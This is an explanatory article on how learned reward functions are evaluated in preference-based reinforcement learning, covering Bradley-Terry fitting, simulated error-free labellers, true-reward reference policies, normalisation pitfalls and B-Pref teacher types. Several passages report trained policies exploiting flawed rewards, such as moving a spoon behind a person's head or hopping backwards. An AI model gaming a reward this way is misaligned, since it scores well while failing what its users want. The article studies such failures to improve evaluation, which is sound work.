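# How learned reward functions are tested against true-reward and error-free reference policies

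## What is tested when a learned reward is tested?

Reward learning infers a reward function from human feedback, such as comparisons, ratings or demonstrations. It is part of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. A reward function gives each step the program takes a number, and training makes behaviour with a high total more frequent. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. Somebody would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but leaves the table dirty. With reward learning, people judge behaviour they can see, and an algorithm fits a function to their judgements.

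The learned reward function is usually a neural network, and reading it reveals little about its quality, so researchers usually train a program on it and measure how well the program does the real task. The score depends on the labels, the fit, the reinforcement learning and the environment. A low score can come from wrong labels or from a training run that failed on a good reward, and a high score can come from an environment where almost anything works. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the program with others trained on rewards whose quality they already know.

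### The basic terms

A robot stands in a hallway with three doors, to rooms A, B and C. The robot's situation at a given moment is the state, and the door it picks is the action. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, each door always leads to its own room, where the episode ends. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each move from a state s by an action a to a next state s′. The true reward, which defines success, is 3 for entering A, 2 for B and 0 for C.

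A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The hallway example has only one step, so the return is the reward of the room entered. Since actions and transitions can involve chance, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average return over the possible outcomes. The best policy always enters A and gets a true return of 3. Regret is the true return lost by following another policy instead of the best one, so a policy that always enters B has a regret of 1.

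Suppose that a learning algorithm assigns rewards of 3 to A, 0 to B and 2 to C. A policy trained on this learned reward still enters A, so its regret is zero. If we lock the door to A and train again, the new policy enters C, where it earns a true reward of 0 instead of the 2 available in B. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to show that judging a reward by its policy yields false positives. This method also yields false negatives when the reward matches what the user wants but the reinforcement-learning algorithm fails to optimise it.

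### From comparisons to a reward

Most of the experiments that matter here learn from preferences. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declares them incomparable, in which case the pair drops out of the data. To turn such choices into a reward function, they assume that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write σ¹ and σ² for the clips and r̂ for the learned reward. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

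$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A gap of 1, as between rooms A and B, gives a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 3, as between A and C, gives about 0.95. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

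The algorithm fits r̂ by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log P over the chosen clips. If people picked A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, while the plain formula makes the probability of a mistake approach zero as the gap grows.

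An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on r̂. In the 2017 experiments, the policy kept producing new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward changed while the policy was still learning. Other experiments collect all the labels first, fit the reward once, and then start reinforcement learning. The choice affects which states the labels cover, and a learned reward can be badly wrong in states they don't cover.

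### Why the labeller is usually a program

With a human labeller, the experimenter has no true reward function to consult and so can't compute a policy's true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason for simulating the human in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function, hides the function from the learner, and uses it both to answer the comparisons and to score the finished policy. The simplest simulated labeller is an error-free teacher, often called an oracle, which always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

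The other reason is that human labels take time to collect. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment with human labels took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. On the simulated-robotics tasks, each curve for simulated labels averages five runs, while the curves for human feedback each come from a single run.

Recent papers still use simulated human feedback. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" with simulated feedback on several robot-locomotion tasks, and with human participants on two. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulates people from a known reward, citing ease of experimentation and reproducibility. For language models, nobody has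 a formula for a good answer, so a large reward model can take its place. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scores two responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into a simulated choice.

Testing with an error-free simulated labeller is less realistic than testing with people. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls access to an oracle a limiting assumption and proposes simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on what the clips show, for instance when a non-expert would overlook a small difference between them. A simulated test can show that a method fails even with an ideal labeller, but success in such a test is much weaker evidence about how the method would do with people.

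### Robust to what?

Papers call a learned reward robust in at least four senses, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

To test the effect of wrong labels, the experimenter flips a share ε of them (the label error rate) and measures how far the policy's true return falls as ε grows. Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses 0.1 and 0.15. These flips affect easy comparisons as often as close ones, whereas errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula occur mostly in near-ties. According to *Residual Reward Models*, no reward function can explain the flipped labels. This is true when the flips produce contradictions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but some other reward would fit any single flipped label.

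A learned reward may also have to train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note that the policy trained alongside the reward (the sampler) can behave well while a fresh policy trained on the frozen reward (the relearner) fails. They argue that the method has then learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid. Such a reward can't be reused to train a policy with a better algorithm.

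Then there is the changed environment: different starting states, different transition dynamics, a locked door.

The remaining sense is robustness to more optimisation, meaning longer training, a larger policy network or a stronger algorithm applied to the same reward in the same environment. More optimisation can make the policy worse when the reward is flawed, because a stronger optimiser is better at finding the states where the reward is too high. McKinney and colleagues cite 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents sometimes earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. Those flawed rewards were hand-written, so the result applies to learned rewards only by analogy.

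The hallway example shows how much the senses can differ. With the learned reward of 3, 0 and 2, any competent new policy walks to A, even after a thousand times more training, but this no longer holds once the door is locked.

### The reference points

Four reference policies recur in these experiments. The experimenter scores all of them on the true reward.

| Reference point | How researchers obtain it | Question it answers |
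|---|---|---|
| True-reward policy | Train directly on the true reward, usually with the same algorithm and training budget as the policy under test | How well does this algorithm do here when the reward is right? |
| Zero-error reference policy | Train on a reward learned from an error-free teacher's labels | How much return goes missing before a single label is wrong? |
| Trivial-reward control | Train on a reward without information about the task: zero, a constant, random numbers | How much of the score comes from the environment and the training procedure alone? |
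| Untrained policy | Run the policy network with its random starting weights | What does behaviour score before any learning? |

The bottom two rows can differ considerably, although they look alike. If an episode ends when a walking robot falls over, a constant reward of 1 per step is enough to teach the robot to stay on its feet, and an untrained policy's score will not reveal this effect. The top row is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit, since some policies trained on learned rewards in the 2017 experiments scored above it. Many papers report a normalised return, which in Lee and colleagues' version is the policy's return divided by that of the true-reward policy.

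The references are most useful together. Write J_true for the return of the true-reward policy, J_0 for that of the zero-error reference policy, and J_ε for that of a policy whose reward came from labels with error rate ε. Then

$$J_{true} - J_\varepsilon = (J_{true} - J_0) + (J_0 - J_\varepsilon)$$

The first bracket is the performance lost when an algorithm has to learn the reward from correct comparisons, and the second is the further loss caused by wrong labels. A paper that reports only the second can make a useless method look robust. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The true-reward policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts and the zero-error reference policy in 1.3%. Flipping a tenth of the labels could have lowered that method's success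 rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, so a graph of success against ε would have been almost flat.

### Two meanings of "zero error"

The itch-scratching result looks odd only if two meanings of "zero error" are confused. The term can mean that no label contradicts the true reward (ε = 0), or that the learned reward exactly recovers the true one, up to changes that leave the optimal policies the same, such as doubling every number. Error-free labels don't guarantee exact recovery, for several separate reasons.

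One reason would hold even with unlimited data. An error-free teacher reveals only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. If the hallway with the locked door to A also had a lift that ended in A half of the time and in C the other half, the lift's expected true return would be 1.5, so the robot should still choose B, for 2. A learned reward of 10, 2 and 0 agrees with every error-free comparison of the three rooms, but it values the lift at 5, so a policy trained on it takes the lift. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that noiseless comparisons are not enough to determine the optimal policy in environments with chance in them. The Bradley-Terry fit does not solve this problem, because once the learned reward ranks every labelled pair correctly, scaling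 up all its differences makes the labels more probable, so the data never determine how large the differences should be.

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can leave less ambiguity about the reward than perfect ones. If the labeller errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and labels every pair many times, the frequency of errors reveals how far apart two clips are in reward. This depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, so it does not justify careless labelling. The result also means that neither kind of "zero error" requires the other.

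Poor coverage probably does more damage in practice. For their largest datasets, Tien and colleagues generated 324 trajectories per task by mixing different amounts of random action into a policy trained on the true reward. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs with the true reward and fitted a neural network to the labels. On pairs of unseen trajectories, the network picked the better one 96.6% of the time for Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, 97.6% for a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and 92.8% for itch scratching. These are good models by the usual standards of supervised learning. But policies trained on them for a million steps succeeded in 10.0% of attempts at Reacher, 60.3% at feeding and 1.3% at itch scratching, while the true-reward policies succeeded in 82.7%, 99.0% and 97.0%.

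In the robot feeding task, for example, nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The network learned to use the signed distance. It therefore gave a higher reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head than for feeding them, and reinforcement learning found a policy that did this. On all three tasks, the learned reward scored its own failing policy above the successful true-reward policy, so bad luck in training does not explain the result.

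These labels came from a fixed dataset, and fresh comparisons during training might have caught the spoon behind the head. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2017, also with simulated labels. When they gathered comparisons only at the start, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies.

New comparisons would not help where the reward model lacks information that the labels depend on. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the model, although the labels still depended on it. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even with the food hidden from it too.

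## What does a policy trained on the true reward show?

The true-reward policy differs from the policy under test only in its reward, so comparing the two helps find the cause of a low score. If both policies do badly, a more accurate reward would probably not have helped much. If the true-reward policy does well, the learned reward is the likely cause.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to choose which comparisons to put to the labeller, and tests the learned rewards by attaching them to a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Every policy learned from this data with the same algorithm, for a million steps and with five random seeds (repeats with different random starting points). The policies with learned rewards matched the true-reward policy or did slightly worse, whichever method had chosen the comparisons. This could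 be because the learned rewards were good, or because almost any reward produces a decent policy from this data. Only a control with a trivial reward can rule out the second explanation.

### Putting the score on a scale

Raw returns differ too much between tasks to average or compare. A good score is about 3,200 for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and over 10,000 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The ratio that Lee and colleagues use removes these differences (J is the true return of the policy under test):

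$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J}{J_{true}}$$

Other papers also subtract a floor, usually the return of a policy that acts at random or has had no training:

$$\text{normalised return with a floor} = \frac{J - J_{floor}}{J_{true} - J_{floor}}$$

Suppose the true-reward policy earns 500, the learned-reward policy 450, and an untrained policy 400. The first formula gives 450/500 = 0.90, but the untrained policy already gets 0.80 on this scale. The second gives 50/100 = 0.50, so training on the learned reward achieved half the improvement that training on the true reward did.

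The first formula also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. If every episode lasts 500 steps and the experimenter adds 1 to the reward at each step, the best policy stays the same and all three returns rise by 500. The first score rises to 950/1,000 = 0.95, while the second stays at 0.50. With negative returns, the first formula can give a worse policy a higher score. If the reward is minus the distance to a target, a true-reward policy might earn −5 and a worse policy −10, for a ratio of 2. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes the usual fix, inverting the ratio, and notes that rewards of mixed sign need some other normalisation.

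Whether the floor matters depends on the task. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the second formula, lists a random score of about 19 and an optimal score of 3,226 for Hopper. A policy with a return of 1,600 gets 0.50 by the first formula and 0.49 by the second. The difference is large only in tasks where a policy that does nothing useful still gets a high return. The choice of floor also matters in those tasks. If a policy trained on a constant reward earned 440 in the invented example, using that return as the floor would reduce the score from 0.50 to 0.17.

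The top of the scale also varies between papers. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* takes its optimal scores from earlier work, and the score for a simulated dog is 1,000 whether it has to stand, walk, trot or run. A fixed score like this makes results comparable across papers, but it can't show whether a bad reward or a weak algorithm caused a low result, because it doesn't come from training the tested algorithm on the true reward. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) keeps the matched true-reward policy but computes the score over all of training, so a policy that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up equally good.

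Readers should check the formula before comparing two papers. The formula printed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) subtracts the floor from the numerator but not the denominator. In the invented example, this would give even the true-reward policy only 0.20. The paper also states that an optimal policy scores 1, which requires subtracting the floor in both places (unless the floor is zero), so the printed formula is probably a mistake. The paper counts any score above 0.9 as near-optimal. To reach 0.9 in the example, a policy needs a return of 490 if the floor is subtracted in both places, but only 450 if it isn't subtracted at all.

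### What has to match

The comparison isolates the reward only if nothing else differs, and quite a lot can differ by accident.

A method's normalised return depends on how well its algorithm does when trained on the true reward. Suppose one method earns 300 and its algorithm also earns 300 on the true reward, while another method earns 810 and its algorithm earns 900. The first scores 1.0 and the second 0.9, although the second policy is far better at the task. Normalised returns based on different true-reward policies can therefore show how much each method loses by learning its reward, but not which finished policy to prefer.

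Pre-training is easier to overlook. PEBBLE, one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues tested, starts with a phase in which the policy seeks out varied states without any task reward, so that the labeller has different behaviours to compare. This phase could help the policy even if the learned reward were poor. Lee and colleagues also pre-trained the policies that used the true reward, so that the benefits of better exploration wouldn't be credited to the learned reward.

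When the learned reward is still changing during training, giving both policies the same number of steps puts the policy trained on it at a disadvantage. Its early steps optimize a function fitted to a handful of labels, so it has fewer steps left once the function is good. Part of the performance gap between the two policies then comes from this delay, which the experimenter can check by training both until neither improves.

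Tuning is the hardest condition to meet. Every reinforcement-learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the experimenter chooses before training. Christiano and colleagues mostly took settings already known to work on ordinary reinforcement-learning tasks and adjusted only one of them, which if anything favoured the true-reward policy. Lee and colleagues optimised all settings separately for each algorithm and environment. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that the best settings often depend on the reward function and vice versa, so using identical settings on both sides isn't neutral either. Equal tuning effort, such as the same number of trial runs for each side, seems a better rule than equal settings. Even then, an experimenter who uses the true return to pick settings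 for the learned reward is relying on information that would not exist in a real application.

Finally, both returns in the ratio are averages over a few noisy runs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports ratios of 0.85 for PEBBLE and 0.90 for a variant of it on a walking task with 1,000 error-free labels, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.16 over ten seeds each. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, which is larger than the difference of 0.05, so the difference could be due to chance. If the true-reward runs happen to have low returns, the ratio also rises for every method divided by them.

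### Scores above 100%

The same table has a ratio of 1.1 for a variant of PrefPPO, the other method in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The standard deviation over the ten seeds is only 0.025, so noise in these runs is unlikely to explain why the ratio is above 1. The ratio can exceed 1 because the true-reward policy's return is only what one algorithm reached with one training budget. In a small gridworld, the experimenter can compute the best policy exactly and use its return as the upper limit, but this is rarely possible in simulated robotics.

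Training on the true reward can fail when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. For example, a maze might give a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, with 20 correct choices needed to reach the exit and four options at each choice. A policy that acts at random finds the exit about once in a trillion episodes, so in practice it never learns. The true-reward policy scores no better than an untrained one, even though its reward is perfect. A policy trained on a learned reward that gives some credit for each correct turn would easily outperform it. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tasks with dense rewards, which give feedback at nearly every step.

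Christiano and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2017. On the simulated-robotics tasks, policies trained with 1,400 error-free labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy got useful feedback earlier. On Ant, a four-legged robot, policies trained with human labels did clearly better than those trained with simulated labels, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

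In the racing game Enduro, the policy that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. Their algorithm has trouble discovering through random exploration how to overtake other cars, and the labellers preferred any progress towards overtaking. But DQN, a different algorithm that learns from the game's score, achieved comparable results. The true reward was therefore good enough to teach this level of play, and the true-reward policy scored low because of the algorithm.

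A more recent analysis explains why even a correct, dense reward can be slow to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study language models, but the idea is easier to see in the hallway with three doors. Suppose that the current policy picks rooms A and B equally often and almost never C. Under the true reward of 3, 2 and 0, the variance of the rewards that the policy receives is 0.25. A reward of 3, 2.99 and 0 ranks the rooms in the same order and has the same best policy, but its variance is 0.000025, since A and B now look almost the same. The policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

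$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so a variance 10,000 times smaller raises this minimum more than twentyfold. It is a lower limit, and the real slowdown can be larger.

Razin and colleagues compared training on several learned rewards with training on the true reward, using a large existing reward model as the true reward. One learned reward ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but its variance was 0.630, against 0.256 for the true reward. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward could raise the true return faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true return of policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner and could even fall. Razin and colleagues also compressed the true reward so that every ranking stayed correct but the variance dropped to 0.111. Policies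 trained on this compressed reward improved more slowly than policies trained on much less accurate rewards.

A score above 100% therefore means that the policy earned more true return than the same algorithm did from the true reward within the same budget. By the benchmark's definition of success, it is the better policy. But the score is not evidence that the learned reward is correct, because a reward can be easy to learn from and still fail under longer training or behind a locked door. Training both policies for much longer, or with a second algorithm, helps tell the explanations apart. If the lead disappears, the learned reward was only faster to learn from in that setting.

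### Is the benchmark's reward true?

The benchmark's reward is true only by definition. Someone wrote it, usually by changing it until training worked. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The paper's experiments suggest that this process produces rewards that suit one algorithm and not others, and that often don't describe the task.

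Booth and colleagues' test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and ranked them by how often the agent was fed over the whole of training. When they changed one hyperparameter and ranked the functions again, the rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, so which reward functions did best depended on the hyperparameter.

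They repeated this across four algorithms with 107 expert-written reward functions. Five of the six correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the highest was 0.25. With one of the reward functions, one algorithm reached a total of about 232,000 fed steps, while another reached only 107 fed steps. The gap shrank but did not close in 30 further runs of each. Some shrinkage was expected because the pair had been picked for its extreme scores.

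These experiments establish that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm, but how common this is remains less certain. The experiments use a single gridworld. Each ranking is based on ten runs per function, and noise in the scores pushes any rank correlation towards zero. The measure also adds up success over all of training, so it favours fast learning as well as good final behaviour.

In the second part of the study, 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward. For 53% of participants, this policy failed to solve the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave the worst state, hungry and thirsty, a reward of −1 and the best state, neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1. The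 participant considered not being thirsty more important than being fed, so hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and thirsty but fed got −0.35. The best policy for this reward stands at the water and drinks forever, repeatedly collecting 0.3. The participant had ranked the states sensibly but forgotten that the agent adds up rewards over time. Most participants (83%) ranked states in this way.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants to whom the test applied (68%) overfitted their rewards. This figure deserves more caution because a reward could fail the test fairly easily. A participant was counted if any reward they had tried and dropped beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin is four steps per episode over 5,000 training episodes, and participants tried about four different rewards each.

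If a benchmark's designers adjusted its reward until one algorithm learned quickly, that algorithm's true-reward policy will be strong, but another's may be weak. The same learned reward could then score 0.8 with the first algorithm and 1.1 with the second. Something similar happened with Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks that includes two of the four tasks Lee and colleagues used. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that someone had replaced the benchmark's original reward functions without documenting the change. They trained the same algorithms on both versions. On a set of ten tasks, one algorithm, PaCo, succeeded in 26.2% of attempts with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. A policy with a 50% success rate would score 1.91 against the old-reward result and 0.68 against the new one.

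"The true reward" may also be two functions, as on Meta-World tasks, where Lee and colleagues take the labels from the dense reward but score the finished policy by its success rate. If the dense reward is a poor guide to success, a learned reward could reproduce it exactly and the policy trained on it could still have a low success rate.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) suggests that some benchmark rewards are poor guides to what people want. In its experiments, language models wrote reward functions as code and revised them after seeing the trained policy. The benchmark's own reward served as the score, and two of the paper's authors also rated videos of the behaviour. On two tasks where a humanoid robot should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To test whether this was an accident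 of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, which earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place.

Across all tasks in the humanoid benchmark, the raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark's score, at 0.26, compared with 0.78 for Meta-World. There were only two raters, and the reward isn't the only cause of the weak correlation, since people can't judge forces or exact speeds from a video. The hand-written policies are stronger evidence, because people can easily see that a robot is hopping backwards instead of walking.

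Comparing a learned reward with a badly designed benchmark reward can still test whether an algorithm can recover a hidden function from comparisons. The bad design matters when somebody concludes from a high normalised return that the robot can walk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking the reward function first, by measuring how well its ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. This check is limited by the quality of the preferences the person states.

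### Measuring the behaviour or the parameters

With a known true reward, the experimenter can also ignore policies and look at how close the learned reward's parameters are to the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora reviewed the measures in use for robots that learn from people and found that most fall into two classes. Reward-based measures, which include regret and the normalised returns above, score the behaviour that the learned reward leads to. Parameter-based measures compare the numbers inside the two reward functions. They apply when the reward of a path T is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as length and comfort:

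$$R(T, w) = w \cdot \varphi(T)$$

The most common parameter-based measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the user's true weights. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a robot drives to a goal along smooth curves, and the features penalise long paths and jerky ones. The user gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Two estimates of these weights, A (0.4, 0.6) and B (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98, so a parameter-based measure gives them the same score. Wilde and Alonso-Mora then computed the best path for each estimate at two goal positions and scored it with the user's weights.

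| | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

For the first goal, the user loses more than six times as much with B as with A, and alignment doesn't show this. This happens because the best path doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small error may leave the path unchanged or send the robot around the other side of an obstacle.

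The second goal shows how the reward-based measure can be misleading. An experimenter who had tested only on the first goal would have chosen A, but B is perfect for the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that any alignment below 1 allows an unlimited loss of reward, and that a score close to 1 in the training environment guarantees nothing about a new environment.

Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also tested randomly generated problems with a car-like robot, a driving simulation and a robot arm that serves drinks. The average correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward was between 0.41 and 0.45 on all three. The correlation between that share in one environment and the same share in another was 0.44 for the car-like robot and 0.48 for the driving simulation, but 0.80 for the arm. These experiments used random weights instead of learned ones. Many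 of those weights were far worse estimates than a decent algorithm would produce, so the figures may not carry over to good estimates.

Most of the rewards in this field are neural networks, whose parameters can't be compared in this way because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Some researchers compare the outputs of the two reward functions instead. For researchers who still compare policies and returns, Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing in several environments, and suggest choosing some of them to make the learned reward fail.

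## What does a reward learned from error-free labels add?

Comparing a policy with the true-reward policy measures its whole shortfall. The error-free reference policy then shows how much of that shortfall comes from wrong labels.

Suppose a policy trained on the true reward scores 900, one trained on a reward learned from error-free labels scores 780, and the same method scores 450 when 20% of the labels are wrong. The gap between the first and last policies is 450 points, of which 120 come from having to learn the reward and 330 from the wrong labels. If a more robust method scores 690 with the same faulty labels, it recovers 240 points. That is 73% of the loss caused by wrong labels (240/330), but 53% of the whole gap (240/450). Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know which reference policy a paper used.

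The robust method also needs its own zero-error reference. If it scores 860 with error-free labels, then errors lower its score by 170 points instead of 330, and 80 points of its 240-point gain come from learning rewards better even when there are no errors.

The 120-point gap can come from too few comparisons, clips that show too little of the possible behaviour, or a reward network that fits the true function badly. With an error-free teacher, the experimenter can vary these one at a time. If doubling the number of comparisons closes the gap, there were too few. The choice of comparisons also matters. Lee and colleagues found that on Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, choosing comparisons the reward model was uncertain about led to higher returns than choosing them at random.

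An example in *Residual Reward Models* suggests that the fitting procedure can limit the policy even when the labels are error-free. A simulated robot arm learns to press a button, and the simulated teacher follows the true reward. When the researchers fitted a network to demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on comparisons, the policy stalled at a 20% success rate. The policy reached 100% when they instead kept the reward from the demonstrations fixed and trained a second network to add corrections to it.

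Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, isolate the effect of the reward in another way. They pre-train a policy on recorded behaviour without any reward, so that it can later follow whichever reward the experimenter supplies. They can then replace the true reward with one learned through the Bradley-Terry formula and keep everything else the same. On two tasks with a two-legged robot, the learned reward led to substantially lower returns than the true reward. Its values bunched in the middle of the range, so the rewards for good and bad steps were too similar.

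Lee and colleagues use "oracle" for the error-free teacher, but *Residual Reward Models* uses it for the policy trained on the true reward. A result "below the oracle" can therefore refer to either part of the gap.

### How B-Pref simulates a labeller

Lee and colleagues' simulated teacher receives two clips and goes through four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward of each clip. If even the better clip falls below a threshold δ_skip, the teacher declines to answer.
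2. If the two sums differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it calls the clips equal.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference from a Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters.
4. It flips the answer with probability ε.

The formula in the third step, for clips of H steps, is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

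The parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and its error rate approaches zero as β goes to infinity. The discount γ gives earlier steps in a clip less weight than later ones, the reverse of the usual discount. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

Six teachers result from changing one setting at a time:

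| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (no errors, no thresholds, γ = 1) | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs often on near-ties and rarely on clear cases |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Flips one answer in ten, however clear the case |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Calls near-ties equal |
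| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The two thresholds rise as the policy improves. Each is a tenth of the total reward that the current policy averages over the length of a clip. If the policy gets a total reward of 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, so each threshold is 3. The Equal teacher would then label two clips with total rewards of 31 and 33 as equal, and the Skip teacher would skip a comparison between clips with total rewards of 1 and 2.

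Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO with all six teachers, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stochastic. They also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% for one clip with 95% for that clip and 5% for the other. This is equivalent to assuming that a tenth of the answers are random. Smoothing makes the reward model less confident about every label without identifying the wrong ones, and it brought only marginal gains even though a tenth of the answers were flipped.

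Testing one fault at a time makes the effects easy to separate. Real labellers presumably have several of these faults at once, and Lee and colleagues note that their program can combine them.

### What error-free labels leave out

An error-free teacher gives the same label whether one clip is better than the other by 0.1 or by 10. The Stochastic teacher picks the better clip 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. The size of the gap can therefore be inferred from how often the teacher errs, which is the theoretical advantage of noisy labels that Skalse and colleagues describe.

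With realistic numbers of labels, this advantage is hard to use. Distinguishing 52.5% from a coin toss by repeating one comparison takes about 1,600 labels, and Lee and colleagues used at most 2,000 for a walking task. At a gap of 10, the teacher errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of labels would distinguish that gap from a gap of 15. A reward model can pool evidence from many different pairs, but the result depends on the model's assumptions about how those pairs are related.

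The Stochastic teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the true reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but a reward gap of 0.1 between the two items in a pair becomes a gap of 1, and the teacher then labels that pair correctly 73% of the time. The same setting, β = 1, therefore produces different amounts of label noise on tasks with different reward scales.

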